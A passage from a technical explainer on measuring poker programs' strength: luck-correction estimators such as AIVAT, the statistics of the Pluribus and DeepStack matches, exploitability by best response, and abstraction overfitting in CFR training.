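| Six-player limit | 18% | 1.5 times |

In limit hold'em, MIVAT reduced variance almost as much as the hand-designed DIVAT, and slightly more when DIVAT's value was added as a feature. In no-limit, the reduction was small. White and Bowling suggest that this was because the players' strategies themselves had high variance or because the features were too simple.

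Correcting for the cards cannot remove all the luck from a result, even with better features, because players also act at random. Suppose a program bluffs on the river 30% of the time with a certain hand, and the opponent would call. The program loses a big pot if its random number generator picks the bluff and a smaller one if it doesn't. The cards are the same in both cases, so the correction leaves this difference in.

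### Averaging over the cards the program might have held

The tester usually knows the strategy of at least one player, the program under test. Bowling, Johanson and colleagues (2008) used this knowledge in *Strategy Evaluation in Extensive Games with Importance Sampling* to get more information from each hand.

Suppose DeepStack holds two nines and the opponent calls its bets to the end. The opponent could not see the nines while betting, so would have acted the same way if DeepStack had held two queens and bet identically. The tester can therefore calculate what DeepStack would have won with every other pair of private cards, given the same betting, public cards and opposing cards. These extra results are called imaginary observations.

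They need weights, because DeepStack would not have bet this way with every holding. The probability of a whole hand is the product of the probability of the cards, of the opponent's actions and of DeepStack's actions. The opponent's factor is the same for all of DeepStack's possible holdings, so it cancels, and the tester never needs to know the opponent's strategy. If w(c) is the probability that DeepStack takes its observed actions with cards c, and v(c) is the payoff with those cards, the estimate is

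$$\frac{\sum_c w(c)\,v(c)}{\sum_c w(c)}$$

This is DeepStack's expected payoff given everything the opponent saw and did, so its average over many hands is the true winning rate.

By itself, the method lowered the standard deviation only from 5,103 to 4,213 mbb in a million hands of limit hold'em between two Alberta programs. Combining it with a simplified version of DIVAT and with imaginary folds at earlier points in the hand lowered the standard deviation to 1,778. The method is more useful for evaluating strategies that didn't play. Bowling and colleagues used the same million hands to estimate the winning rate of another program, and the combined method had a standard deviation of 2,514 mbb, compared with 62,543 for simply reweighting the observed payoffs.

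Like DIVAT, the method needs the opponent's cards even after a fold. When the researchers hid those cards, as at a real table, the methods lost their guarantee of being unbiased. A version of DIVAT that used plain winnings for hands where the cards stayed hidden was off by 81 mbb/hand, more than a sizable professional edge. Averaging over the program's possible cards showed no significant bias, though nothing guarantees that it is unbiased.

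### AIVAT: correcting for the program's own choices

AIVAT combines the two ideas and adds corrections for the random actions of a player whose strategy is known. If the tester knows that DeepStack bluffs 30% of the time in some situation, the choice to bluff is a chance event with known probabilities, like the turn of a card.

The estimator works with groups of situations. A group G contains all situations with the same betting, the same public cards and the same opposing cards, which differ only in the known player's private cards. For each situation h in G, let π(h) be the part of its probability that comes from the deck and the known player, leaving out the opponent's part. Let π(h,a) be the same for the situation after action a, where an action can also be a card from the deck. Let u(h,a) be the value function's estimate after that action. Then

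$$p(a)=\frac{\sum_{h\in G}\pi(h,a)}{\sum_{h\in G}\pi(h)},\qquad U(a)=\frac{\sum_{h\in G}\pi(h,a)\,u(h,a)}{\sum_{h\in G}\pi(h,a)}$$

Here p(a) is the probability of action a in the group, and U(a) is the average estimated value after it. If the action that took place was o, the correction is

$$k_G=\sum_a p(a)\,U(a)-U(o)$$

The AIVAT estimate for a hand is the average payoff over imaginary observations plus the corrections for every group that the hand passed through:

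$$\text{AIVAT}=\frac{\sum_{z\in W}\pi(z)\,v(z)}{\sum_{z\in W}\pi(z)}+\sum_G k_G$$

W is the set of endings that differ from the real one only in the known player's private cards, and v(z) is the payoff at ending z.

The proof that the estimate is unbiased has two steps:

1. Each correction averages zero. The opponent cannot tell the situations in G apart, so the opponent's part of the probability is the same for all of them and cancels. Once play has reached G, action a therefore occurs with probability exactly p(a). The average of U(o) is then Σ p(a)U(a), which is the other term in k_G, and the difference averages zero.
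2. The first term averages to the true winning rate. By the same cancellation, it is the expected payoff given that the hand ended somewhere in W, and averaging it over all possible W gives the overall expected payoff.

Neither step depends on the quality of u. A bad value function leaves more noise, but the average is still correct. The proof requires u to be fixed before the tester sees the hands, since otherwise U(o) could depend on which action o turned out to be. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, show that a value function fitted to the evaluation data can give badly misleading results.

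The proof also holds whatever strategy the opponent uses, so a human can't improve their expected corrected score by tailoring their play to the correction formula. This was important because the study awarded prizes by corrected score.

DeepStack works out its strategy during play by calculating a few actions ahead, and neural networks estimate the value of each possible private hand beyond that point. This gives the tester what AIVAT needs: the exact probabilities of the program's actions and a detailed value function, fixed by training before the study.

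### One hand of Leduc poker, step by step

Burch and colleagues, who developed AIVAT, illustrate it with a hand of Leduc poker but give no numbers for the calculation. The example below uses their hand with an invented strategy and invented values.

Each player antes one chip. Bets are two chips in the first round and four in the second. A player whose card matches the public card wins, and otherwise the higher card wins. Player 1, whose strategy the tester knows, has the queen of spades, and the opponent has the king of spades. Both check in the first round. The public card is the jack of hearts. Player 1 checks, the opponent bets four chips, and player 1 calls, losing five chips including the ante.

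The opponent would have seen the same actions if player 1 had held any of four cards. The table shows how often player 1 takes those actions with each card.

| Player 1's card | Checks in round 1 | Checks after the jack | Calls the bet | Product | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J♠ | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | +5 |
| Q♠ | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | −5 |
| Q♥ | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | −5 |
| K♥ | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |

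The four weights are equal, so the first term of the estimate is (5 − 5 − 5 + 0)/4, or −1.25 chips. Averaging over player 1's possible cards has already removed most of the loss.

The corrections are computed backwards through the hand. When player 1 faces the bet, the weights of the four cards are 1/2, 1, 1 and 1/2, which total 3. Player 1 calls with a total weight of 2, so the probability of a call is 2/3. A fold always loses one chip, and a call loses 1.25 chips on average. The value before the choice is 2/3 × (−1.25) + 1/3 × (−1) = −1.167, so the correction is −1.167 − (−1.25) = +0.083.

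After the jack appears, the weights are 1, 1, 1 and 1/2. Player 1 bets only with half of its jacks, so it checks with probability 3/3.5, or 6/7. Suppose the value function gives −1 after a check and +3 after a bet. The value before the choice is then −0.429, and the correction is +0.571.

Before the public card, player 1 may still hold either jack. The public card is a king with probability 2/9 and a jack or queen with probability 7/9. Suppose the estimates are −1.5 after a king, which gives the opponent a pair, and −0.429 after a jack or queen. The weighted average is −0.667. The jack was therefore slightly lucky for player 1, so the correction is −0.667 − (−0.429) = −0.238.

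The remaining corrections work in the same way, with these invented values:

| What happened | Average value before | Value after | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 calls | −1.167 | −1.250 | +0.083 |
| Player 1 checks after the jack | −0.429 | −1.000 | +0.571 |
| The public card is a jack | −0.667 | −0.429 | −0.238 |
| Player 1 checks in round 1 | −0.900 | −1.000 | +0.100 |
| The opponent receives a king | −0.100 | −0.900 | +0.800 |
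| Player 1 has the first seat | 0 | −0.100 | +0.100 |

The corrections add up to 1.417, so the AIVAT estimate is −1.25 + 1.417 = +0.167 chips. Player 1 lost five chips on this hand, but AIVAT counts it as a small gain.

That gain comes from the opponent's two actions, which AIVAT doesn't correct for because the tester doesn't know the opponent's strategy. The opponent's check in round 1 raised player 1's value by 0.333, from −1 to −0.667, and the later bet lowered it by 0.167, from −1 to −1.167, for a net gain of 0.167. If the tester also knew the opponent's strategy and the values were perfect, correcting for these actions would remove the gain, and every hand would give exactly the true winning rate.

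### Checking the estimator against known answers

Zinkevich and colleagues tested DIVAT in self-play, where the true winning rate is zero. In a 70,000-hand match of limit hold'em, DIVAT reduced the standard deviation from 4.9 to 2.1 small bets. Burch and colleagues also used self-play to test AIVAT, in Leduc poker and no-limit hold'em.

A self-play match cannot catch every fault, because an estimator that always returned zero would pass. So Burch and colleagues also matched the Leduc equilibrium strategy against a player that calls or raises at random, for which they could calculate the true value, 0.694 chips per hand. In the table, AIVAT uses the strategy of only one player, and amounts are in chips. The Leduc matches had 100,000 hands each and the no-limit matches had a million.

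| Match | True winning rate | Raw average | Raw standard deviation | AIVAT average | AIVAT standard deviation | Fewer hands needed by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc, self-play | 0 | 0.014 | 3.513 | −0.0001 | 0.006 | about 300,000 |
| Leduc, against the random player | 0.694 | 0.717 | 5.761 | 0.691 | 1.437 | 16 |
| No-limit, self-play | 0 | 0.039 | 25.96 | 0.002 | 8.10 | 10 |
| No-limit, against a much stronger program | unknown | −0.100 | 26.31 | −0.110 | 8.30 | 10 |

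The first row is close to the best possible case. The value function came from solving the game for the same equilibrium that both copies played, so its estimates were almost exact. (The average is still about four standard errors from zero. Rounding in the stored values or a few extreme hands could explain an error of a ten-thousandth of a chip, and it has no practical importance.)

In the second row the value function still assumes that both sides play an equilibrium strategy, which poorly describes a player who never folds. The estimate remains within one standard error of the true value, but the number of hands needed falls by a smaller factor, 16. Knowing the random player's strategy as well made the result slightly worse, raising the standard deviation from 1.437 to 1.782, because an extra correction removes noise only if the values behind it are good.

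In no-limit hold'em, where the big blind was two chips, the misleading raw lead of 19 mbb/hand in the earlier self-play example falls to about 1 mbb/hand after correction, with a standard error of 4. Burch and colleagues' value function came from a very simplified version of the game that could not tell most card combinations apart, but each step still reduced the noise. MIVAT alone lowered the standard deviation from 25.96 to 21.29 chips, adding imaginary observations lowered it to 16.07, and AIVAT lowered it to 8.10. Much of the noise therefore came from the program's own choices and their interaction with its hidden cards.

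By the detection formula, an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 10 mbb/hand would now require about 1.3 million hands instead of 13 million. Two programs can easily play that many, but it is still far too many for people.

### What the correction saved in the human match

The DeepStack study had better value estimates than the self-play test, and Schmid, one of DeepStack's developers, notes that AIVAT was more effective with them. The published version of the AIVAT paper (Burch et al., 2018) reports that the technique lowered the standard deviation by 85% and that the match needed 44 times fewer hands to support the same conclusion.

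The intervals in the same paper imply a smaller reduction in the number of hands needed. The overall interval shrank from ±220 to ±40, a factor of 5.5, which corresponds to 30 times fewer hands. Among the eleven players who finished, the reduction factor ranged from about 21 for Parlavecchio to 47 for Shrimankar. A factor of 30 is safer for planning a similar match.

Even with thirty times fewer hands, detecting a small skill difference takes a lot of play. The corrected interval implies a standard deviation of about 4.3 big blinds per hand, compared with 24 for raw chips and about 14 for the Claudico and Libratus matches. An 80% chance of detecting a professional edge of 50 mbb/hand would therefore require about 59,000 corrected hands. DeepStack's lead was nearly ten times that edge, so about 600 corrected hands would have been enough.

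DeepStack's lead was larger than Libratus's, but that doesn't show it was the stronger program. Libratus played heads-up specialists, while DeepStack faced a mixed group of professionals, many of whom left early. AIVAT removes the luck of the cards and of the program's choices, but it doesn't correct for the choice of opponents.

The correction also works in formats other than a long series of separate hands. DeepStack played 28 freezeouts, matches in which the chips carry over from hand to hand until one player has them all. It won 14 and lost 14, so the plain estimate of its chance of winning is 0.5 ± 0.2. For the value function, Burch and colleagues used a player's share of the chips in play, a rough but sensible guess at the chance of winning. The corrected estimate was 0.59 ± 0.018, so 28 matches were enough to show that DeepStack had the advantage.

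The saving matters most when each hand is expensive. *PokerSkill* (2026), which evaluates language models at poker, reports that AIVAT reduces variance 30-fold, making 5,000 hands as informative as about 150,000 uncorrected ones. At its quoted price of $70 to $300 per 1,000 hands for leading models, playing 150,000 hands would cost $10,500 to $45,000 for each version tested.

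## Pluribus: a chip loss reported as a win

AIVAT left DeepStack's estimated winning rate almost unchanged, but it changed a loss into an estimated win for Pluribus, Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm's program for six-player no-limit hold'em. In a 2019 match, Pluribus played 10,000 hands against professionals and finished about 70,000 chips behind, or seven full stacks. After applying AIVAT, Brown and Sandholm reported that it had won 48 mbb/hand.

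### Five professionals and one program

*Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) reports an experiment with a pool of thirteen professionals, each with at least $1 million in poker winnings. On each of twelve days, five of them played at a table with one copy of Pluribus. They knew which player was the program but knew one another only by aliases.

The researchers randomized the seating order each day because at a table of six it matters who acts right after whom. The seats rotated after every hand, so each player held every position once in six hands. Each player started every hand with 10,000 chips, or 100 big blinds.

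The professionals shared $50,000. Each earned between $0.40 and $1.60 per hand, depending on a winning rate corrected for luck. They learned that rate only after the experiment, so nobody could know they were behind and start gambling to catch up.

The researchers had asked for 10,000 hands and used a one-sided test at the 95% level. Such a test asks only whether the program is better than break-even, and the average has to lie 1.645 standard errors above zero, not 1.96 in either direction. The professionals played 13 hands too many, and the researchers left these out, although they would have raised the corrected winning rate from 47.7 to 50.9 mbb/hand. (Brown's employer, Facebook AI (2019), announced a p-value of 0.021, while the paper gives 0.028. A rate of 50.9 with the same standard error gives 0.021, so the announcement probably included the extra hands.)

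### Behind in chips, ahead after the correction

The raw result comes from Kim and Sandholm, who worked from the published record of the hands.

| Measure | Pluribus's winning rate (mbb/hand) | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | −70 | 88 | −242 to +102 |
| AIVAT | +48 | 25 | −1 to +97 |

Both rows are estimates of the same true winning rate, but the first is very imprecise. A program with a true winning rate of 48 mbb/hand would still be behind in chips after 10,000 hands about 29% of the time.

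The gap of 118 mbb/hand between the two estimates is not surprising either. Its standard error depends on how the estimates are correlated, but is between 88 − 25 = 63 and 88 + 25 = 113, so the gap is 1.0 to 1.9 standard errors. If the luck that AIVAT removes is uncorrelated with what remains, which is roughly true of a good correction, the standard error is 84, and luck would produce a gap this large in about one match in six.

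Pluribus's bad luck seems to have come mostly after the deal. Brown and Sandholm also list a result for each professional, from which they subtracted only the expected value of everyone's private cards. The average of these results, weighted by hands played, is a gain of about 73 mbb/hand for the humans, nearly the same as their gain in chips. The shift to +48 mbb/hand for Pluribus must therefore come from the public cards, Pluribus's random choices and AIVAT's averaging over the other cards Pluribus might have held.

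At a dollar per chip, Pluribus lost about $700 every 100 hands in the match, but press reports presented the corrected figure as money won. Science News' *Artificial intelligence has now pretty much conquered poker* reported that Pluribus took about $480 from its opponents every 100 hands, and Scientific American's *Humans Fold* reported that it won money. The $480 is an estimate of what it would win on average over a much longer match.

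### How strong the evidence is

Pluribus's corrected lead is 1.91 standard errors. If its true winning rate were zero, it would do at least this well in 2.8% of matches, which is the one-sided p-value. The two-sided p-value is 5.6%, so the 95% interval in the table just includes zero. The one-sided test is defensible because the question was whether Pluribus was stronger than the professionals, but the lead is significant at the 5% level only under that test. Libratus's lead was significant under both tests.

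The match was also rather short. AIVAT reduced the standard deviation from 8.8 to 2.5 big blinds per hand, which has the same effect on precision as playing about 12 times as many hands. But if the true edge was 50 mbb/hand, 10,000 hands gave only a 64% chance of a significant result. By the two-sided formula, an 80% chance would take 19,600 hands.

In a second experiment, two professionals, Chris Ferguson and Darren Elias, each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus. To reduce the noise further, the researchers replayed every hand with another copy of Pluribus in the human's place and subtracted that copy's result from the human's. Elias lost 40 mbb/hand with a standard error of 22, and Ferguson lost 25 with a standard error of 20. Their average loss was 33 with a standard error of 15, for a one-sided p-value of 0.014. Fisher's method, a standard way to combine independent tests,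 gives a p-value of about 0.0035 for the two experiments, which is good evidence that Pluribus had an edge over these players in at least one of the two formats.

The evidence is weaker against the very best players. Facebook AI reports that Linus Loeliger, whom many consider the best player of this form of poker, later lost 5 mbb/hand to five copies of Pluribus, with a standard error of 10 mbb/hand, which is compatible with a tie.

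### Fitting the value function to the hands

The correction changed Pluribus's chip loss into a reported win, so the tester's freedom in making that correction matters. Kim and Sandholm showed the problems that arise when the tester chooses the value function after seeing the hands.

They did not have Pluribus's action probabilities, so they corrected only for the cards. Their value function had a separate adjustable number θ for each situation that came up, or might have come up with a different card. The corrected payoff of a hand z is then

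$$\hat v(z)=b(z)+\sum_h c_h(z)\,\theta_h$$

where b(z) and the coefficients c_h(z) follow from the hand and the known card probabilities. A computer can adjust the θs step by step toward any goal.

The first goal was to minimize variance. After 250 steps, all fourteen players, including Pluribus, appeared to win between 2,006 and 2,064 mbb/hand, which is impossible in a zero-sum game. Pluribus's figure was 2,062 with a standard error of 25, the same standard error as in the genuine AIVAT result, so a small standard error alone does not show that a correction is sound.

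Kim and Sandholm's second goal was to make the t-statistic, the average divided by its standard error, strongly positive or negative. With one set of values Pluribus won by 93 standard errors, and with another it lost by 95. They could make every player appear to win or lose on the same hands, with p-values below 10⁻⁶⁰ each time.

A smaller example shows why the proof of unbiasedness does not prevent this. Suppose one card decides a hand. A high card pays +1, a low card pays −1, and the two are equally likely. After a high card the correction is the average value minus the value that occurred:

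$$\tfrac12\,[V(\text{high})+V(\text{low})]-V(\text{high})=\tfrac12\,[V(\text{low})-V(\text{high})]$$

After a low card, the correction is the same number with the opposite sign, so the corrections average to zero for any V chosen beforehand. But a tester who has already seen a high card can make V(low) larger than V(high) by 2, which adds 1 to the payoff and gives a corrected result of +2. If the next hand brings a low card, the tester can make V(high) larger than V(low) by 6, which adds 3 and again gives +2. Choosing V this way gives every hand a score of +2, with no variance, although nobody can win more than 1 in this game.

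Here V depends on the card, which the proof does not allow. A single function could not assign both pairs of values to the same situation. But in six-player no-limit hold'em, most situations after the first few actions occur only once in 10,000 hands, so the values for almost every hand can be adjusted separately.

Kim and Sandholm's remedy is to choose the value function before seeing the evaluation data, which can be done using the program's self-play or other hands. In their later estimates, they divided the hands into ten parts and scored each part with a function trained on the other nine. Choosing among several functions after seeing the data would be a milder form of the same fault. Their card-only estimates for Pluribus, all from the same 10,000 hands, range from −98 to 0 mbb/hand.

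They call the 2019 result correct and know of no published use of AIVAT that breaks the rule. However, Sandholm is an author of both papers, and outsiders cannot repeat the calculation because it requires Pluribus's action probabilities. Brown and Sandholm withheld the program's code because people play poker for money.

### Weighting hands by their uncertainty

Kim and Sandholm's second proposal concerns the average itself. A value function is more reliable in some situations than in others, and some learning methods give an uncertainty with every prediction. These uncertainties carry through the formula above to a variance σₜ² for the corrected payoff v̂ₜ of each hand t. Instead of counting all hands equally, the tester can give each the weight 1/σₜ²:

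$$\bar v^{*}=\frac{\sum_t \hat v_t/\sigma_t^2}{\sum_t 1/\sigma_t^2},\qquad \mathrm{Var}(\bar v^{*})=\frac{1}{\sum_t 1/\sigma_t^2}$$

If the estimates are independent, no other weights give a smaller variance. Kim and Sandholm tried this with two main kinds of value function. Standard errors are in brackets, and all figures are in mbb/hand.

| Value function | Equal weights | Inverse-variance weights | Estimated bias |
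|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | −25 (99) | −22 (75) | 3 |
| Bayesian ridge regression | −80 (83) | 0 (74) | 80 |

The Gaussian process cut the standard error by 24.5% compared with equal weights, so a match needs 43% fewer hands (0.755² is 0.57). But to save computing time, the researchers trained this function on only 1,000 hands at a time, and with equal weights it was noisier than the plain chip count, which has a standard error of 88. Compared with the chip count, the Gaussian process needs about 27% fewer hands. AIVAT with Pluribus's own probabilities had a standard error of 25, far lower than either.

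The weights introduce bias if they are correlated with the payoffs. For many hands the bias approaches

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,\hat v)}{E[w]}$$

where w is the weight of a hand. Kim and Sandholm argue that their models avoid this because the predicted value and its uncertainty are independent under the models' assumptions. Their own figures for ridge regression suggest otherwise, since the estimated bias of 80 is much larger than the saving of 9 in the standard error. A likely reason is that the value function uses features multiplied by the size of the pot, which makes its predictions least certain in big pots. The weighted average then consists mostly of small pots, where nobody wins or loses much, and moves toward zero.

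The results of the three professionals who played against five copies of Pluribus show the same effect on a small scale. On average they lost 23 mbb/hand. With inverse-variance weights, the figure drops to 13, because Loeliger, who lost the least, also has the smallest standard error and receives 69% of the weight. His small loss and small standard error are probably connected, since a person who plays much like Pluribus gets nearly the same results as the copy that replays the hands.

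The method is safe only if the estimated bias is small compared with the reduction in the standard error. This is true for the Gaussian process, with an estimated bias of 3 and a reduction of 24, but not for ridge regression.

### Why more players make a match harder to interpret

The guarantee that an equilibrium strategy cannot lose on average does not hold with three or more players. *Securing Equal Share* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a game in which three players each choose 0 or 1. If all three agree, nobody wins or loses. Otherwise the two in the majority win 1/2 each and the third player loses 1.

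"Everyone chooses 0" and "everyone chooses 1" are both equilibria, because anyone who switches alone loses 1. If one player follows the first equilibrium while the other two follow the second, that player loses 1 every round, although all three are playing equilibrium strategies. Choosing 0 or 1 with equal probability is also an equilibrium strategy, but it loses an average of 1/2 per round against two players who always choose 1.

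Ge and colleagues prove that no strategy can secure an equal share of the payoffs in every such game unless the opponents all play the same way and adapt only to a limited degree. Even then, the player has to learn from how the opponents play. Pluribus does not adapt to its opponents, so it has no such guarantee.

Requiring the payoffs to add up to zero doesn't restore the guarantee. A construction in *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game* (2018) takes any two-player game, including one in which both players can lose at once, and adds a third player who makes no choices and whose payoff balances the other two. The new game is zero-sum but has all the difficulties of the original.

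A related problem occurs in three-player Kuhn poker, which is played with four cards. Szafron, Gibson and Sturtevant (2013), in *A Parameterized Family of Equilibrium Profiles for Three-Player Kuhn Poker*, describe a family of equilibria in which the second player always loses 1/48 chip per hand. By betting weak cards more often, that player can raise the first player's loss from 1/48 to 1/32 chip without changing their own. The third player receives the difference. The first player's results in a match could therefore get worse even though only the second player's strategy has changed.

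A six-player winning rate therefore depends on the whole table. The +48 mbb/hand is Pluribus's average against this pool of thirteen, weighted by how often each took part, and five other equally skilled opponents could produce a different figure. Two-player exploitability does not limit the possible loss either, because several opponents together can make a player lose more than any one of them could alone.

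Brown and Sandholm accept this and pursue the practical goal of a program that consistently beats elite professionals. Matches are therefore the main evidence of Pluribus's strength, whereas for Libratus they could supplement the theory of equilibrium play. Pluribus's matches are also harder to arrange. In *Pluribus*, gwern quotes Brown explaining that a program takes part in fewer hands at a larger table, and that the researchers need more professionals and have to coordinate their schedules.

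The format with five copies of Pluribus tests only whether a particular player can profit by departing from Pluribus's strategy. A person who played exactly like Pluribus would break even on average, since all six players would be using the same strategy. Elias's and Ferguson's losses are evidence that their departures from that strategy cost them money. But the losses don't rule out that someone else could find a profitable departure.

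## Poker competition winners tested against a best response

For six-player hold'em, matches are the main evidence of strength. In a two-player game, researchers can also calculate how much a perfect opponent, called a best response, would win, if the game is small enough. Heads-up limit hold'em is small enough, but until 2011 nobody could do the calculation in a reasonable time, so when Polaris beat professionals in 2008, its developers did not know how much a best response could win from it. *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* (Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, 2011) presented a method that takes about a day. Johanson and colleagues tried it on competition programs and found that two programs could tie in a match although one was almost three times as exploitable as the other.

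### Walking the tree of public events

The obvious method visits every state of the game once, where a state includes both players' private cards. Limit hold'em has 9.17 × 10^17 states, so one pass would take about ten years at three billion states per second. Johanson and colleagues walk through public states instead. A public state is everything known to a spectator who sees the bets and the public cards but no private ones. For each seat, the walk goes like this:

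1. Start with a list that has one entry for each of the 1,326 two-card holdings the tested strategy might have.
2. Whenever the tested strategy acts, multiply each entry by the probability that it takes this action with that holding.
3. When a hand ends, calculate the payoff of each of the best response's own holdings against the whole list.
4. Work back toward the start. Where the best response has a choice, keep the best action for each of its holdings separately. Where the tested strategy or the dealer acts, add up the values of the branches.

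Strategy A from the Kuhn poker section is a short example. It bets only the king and folds everything else to a bet. The best response plays in seat 2. If A checks, the list is 1 for the jack, 1 for the queen and 0 for the king. If A bets, the list is 0, 0 and 1.

| Best response's card | After A checks | After A bets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | bets, and A's queen folds: +1 | folds to the king: −1 | 0 |
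| Queen | beats A's jack: +1 | folds to the king: −1 | 0 |
| King | beats A's jack and queen: +2 | cannot happen | +2 |

The total is 2 chips over six equally likely deals, or 1/3 chip per hand, which matches the earlier result.

Most of the time saved comes from using the same list for all the best response's holdings. In hold'em, this means the calculation reads the tested strategy once per public state instead of up to 1,326 times. Johanson and colleagues estimate that this alone made it about 110 times faster. Sorting the holdings by strength speeds up step 3 by a factor of 7.7, because one pass down the sorted list replaces a comparison of every pair. Treating boards that differ only by a swap of suits as the same board shrinks the tree by a factor of 21.5. The remaining work splits into 24,570 independent pieces of about 4.5 minutes each, which take 76 days on one processor or just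 over a day on 72. The result has no confidence interval because the method covers every deal instead of a sample.

### Seven programs from the 2010 competition

The researchers calculated the exploitability of seven entrants in the 2010 limit competition with help from the programs' developers. *Robust Strategies and Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, 2016) lists these figures alongside the match results. Rockhopper won the event decided by elimination, and PULPO won the one decided by total winnings. All figures are in mbb/hand, with 95% intervals for the matches.

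| Program | Result against Rockhopper | Result against PULPO | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean (elimination entry) | −3 ± 2 | +2 ± 4 | 135 |
| Hyperborean (total-winnings entry) | −1 ± 4 | +9 ± 4 | 141 |
| GGValuta | −7 ± 2 | +1 ± 5 | 237 |
| Rockhopper | – | +7 ± 5 | 300 |
| GS6 | −37 ± 6 | −32 ± 6 | 318 |
| PULPO | −9 ± 2 | – | 399 |
| Littlerock | −77 ± 5 | −125 ± 5 | 422 |

The clearest case of a winner being more exploitable than the loser is PULPO against GS6. PULPO won by 32 mbb/hand, although a best response wins 81 mbb/hand more from PULPO than from GS6. This is partly because PULPO always picks a single action in each situation, which makes it easier to exploit but wins more from weak opponents. Rockhopper beat GGValuta by 7 mbb/hand and the first Hyperborean by 3, and was more exploitable than both.

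A match gives only a lower bound on exploitability, and that bound can be far below the true value. Littlerock's loss to PULPO shows that Littlerock's exploitability is at least about 120, but the true figure is 422. For the two Hyperborean entries, these matches give a lower bound close to zero.

All seven programs are far less exploitable than simple strategies. A strategy that always calls loses 1,163 mbb/hand to its best response, and one that always raises loses 3,698 mbb/hand. Still, even the least exploitable program could lose more than 2.5 times what would be a sizable edge for a professional.

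Competition results and exploitability can also agree. In 2012 Johanson repeated the calculation for four entrants, and Slumbot, which won both limit events that year, was the least exploitable at 91 mbb/hand.

### Overfitting to a simplified game

Most of the strongest programs of this period were built in the same way. Developers sorted similar holdings into groups called buckets, and the program treated all holdings in a bucket alike, which produced a smaller game known as an abstraction. An algorithm such as counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) then played the smaller game against itself, shifting toward actions that would have earned more, until it was close to an equilibrium of that game. Developers assumed that a finer abstraction, or a more accurate solution, would be harder to beat in the real game.

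Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues (2009) showed in *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games* that this assumption can fail. They used Leduc poker, which is small enough for exact calculation. In some versions, players could not tell a jack from a queen. They solved each version and measured how exploitable seat 1's strategy was in the original game. The figures are in thousandths of a small bet per hand, where a small bet is two chips.

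| Seat 1's view in training | Seat 2's view in training | Exploitability of seat 1's strategy |
|---|---|---|
| confuses jack and queen | confuses jack and queen | 272 |
| sees everything | confuses jack and queen | 349 |
| confuses jack and queen | sees everything | 69 |
| sees everything | sees everything | 0 |

Giving seat 1 a perfect view of its cards raised its strategy's exploitability from 272 to 349, probably because seat 1 learned to take advantage of an opponent who confuses jacks with queens, which a real opponent doesn't do. The third row supports this explanation, because seat 1 with the blurred view did much better after training against an opponent who sees everything.

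Waugh and colleagues prove that if the training opponent sees everything, giving seat 1 a finer view can't lower its guaranteed payoff in the real game. The solution in that case is the strategy with the highest such payoff among those that seat 1's view allows, and a finer view only adds strategies to choose from.

In limit hold'em, Johanson and colleagues found that finer buckets of the same kind steadily lowered exploitability. Longer training, however, sometimes raised it. Johanson reports that in one abstraction with 57 million decision points, a CFR strategy reached an exploitability of 277 mbb/hand after 45 minutes on a 48-core computer. Its exploitability then rose to 305, even as the strategy kept getting closer to equilibrium in the simplified game. In a second abstraction of almost the same size, exploitability fell to 241 and then rose to 289. Machine-learning researchers call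 this overfitting, where the result keeps improving on the training problem while it gets worse on the real one.

Training with the wrong payoffs could slightly reduce exploitability. The developers trained one version of Polaris with payoffs that gave the winner of each hand 7% extra. Its exploitability was 227, compared with 235 for a version trained with the true payoffs.

Johanson and three colleagues then looked for a training method that doesn't overfit. Their algorithm, CFR-BR, restricts one player to the buckets and trains it against an unrestricted opponent who plays close to a best response. It approaches the least exploitable strategy that the buckets allow. The table compares its results, in mbb/hand, with those of ordinary training in the same two abstractions.

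| Buckets per betting round | Exploitability after ordinary training | Exploitability after CFR-BR | Match result of CFR-BR against ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 305 | 93 | loses by 24 to 26 |
| 9,000 | 289 | 61 | loses by 17 to 19 |

In both cases the winning strategy is more than three times as exploitable as the losing one. The ordinary strategy is close to an equilibrium of the simplified game, so no strategy that uses the same buckets can beat it by much. CFR-BR gives up some of that protection to defend against opponents who aren't limited to the buckets. CFR-BR strategies also lost more than ordinary ones to Hyperborean's 2011 entry, which had a far finer abstraction.

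The training method can matter more than the abstraction's size. With only three buckets per round, CFR-BR produced a strategy with an exploitability of 176 that was small enough to fit on a 1.44-megabyte floppy disk. Of the seven programs from 2010, only the two Hyperborean entries were harder to exploit.

### Cepheus and a lifetime of play

By 2012, the best CFR-BR strategy had an exploitability of 27 mbb/hand, and Johanson concluded that buckets would not reduce it to 1 mbb/hand. For Cepheus, finished in 2014, Bowling and colleagues did not use buckets. They merged only positions that differ by a swap of suits, which left 1.38 × 10^13 decision points. Training took 68.5 days on 200 machines with 24 processor cores each, or about 900 core-years, and filled 10.9 terabytes of disk space.

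The strategy's exploitability is 0.986 mbb/hand. This kind of training brings exploitability toward zero without reaching it, so the researchers needed a threshold for calling the game solved. They call a game "essentially solved" if a lifetime of human play could not distinguish the strategy from a perfect one with 95% confidence.

Suppose a person plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, every day for 70 years. That makes

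$$200 \times 12 \times 365 \times 70 = 61{,}320{,}000 \text{ hands}$$

With a standard deviation of 5 big blinds per hand, the standard error over a lifetime is 5/√61,320,000, or 0.00064 big blinds. A one-sided test at the 95% level requires a lead of 1.64 standard errors, which gives a threshold of

$$1.64 \times 0.64 \approx 1.05 \text{ mbb/hand}$$

Someone who played a perfect best response to Cepheus for a whole lifetime would win an average of 0.986 mbb/hand. That is 1.54 standard errors above zero, just under the 1.64 needed for 95% confidence of finishing ahead, so the player would have about a 6% chance of finishing behind.

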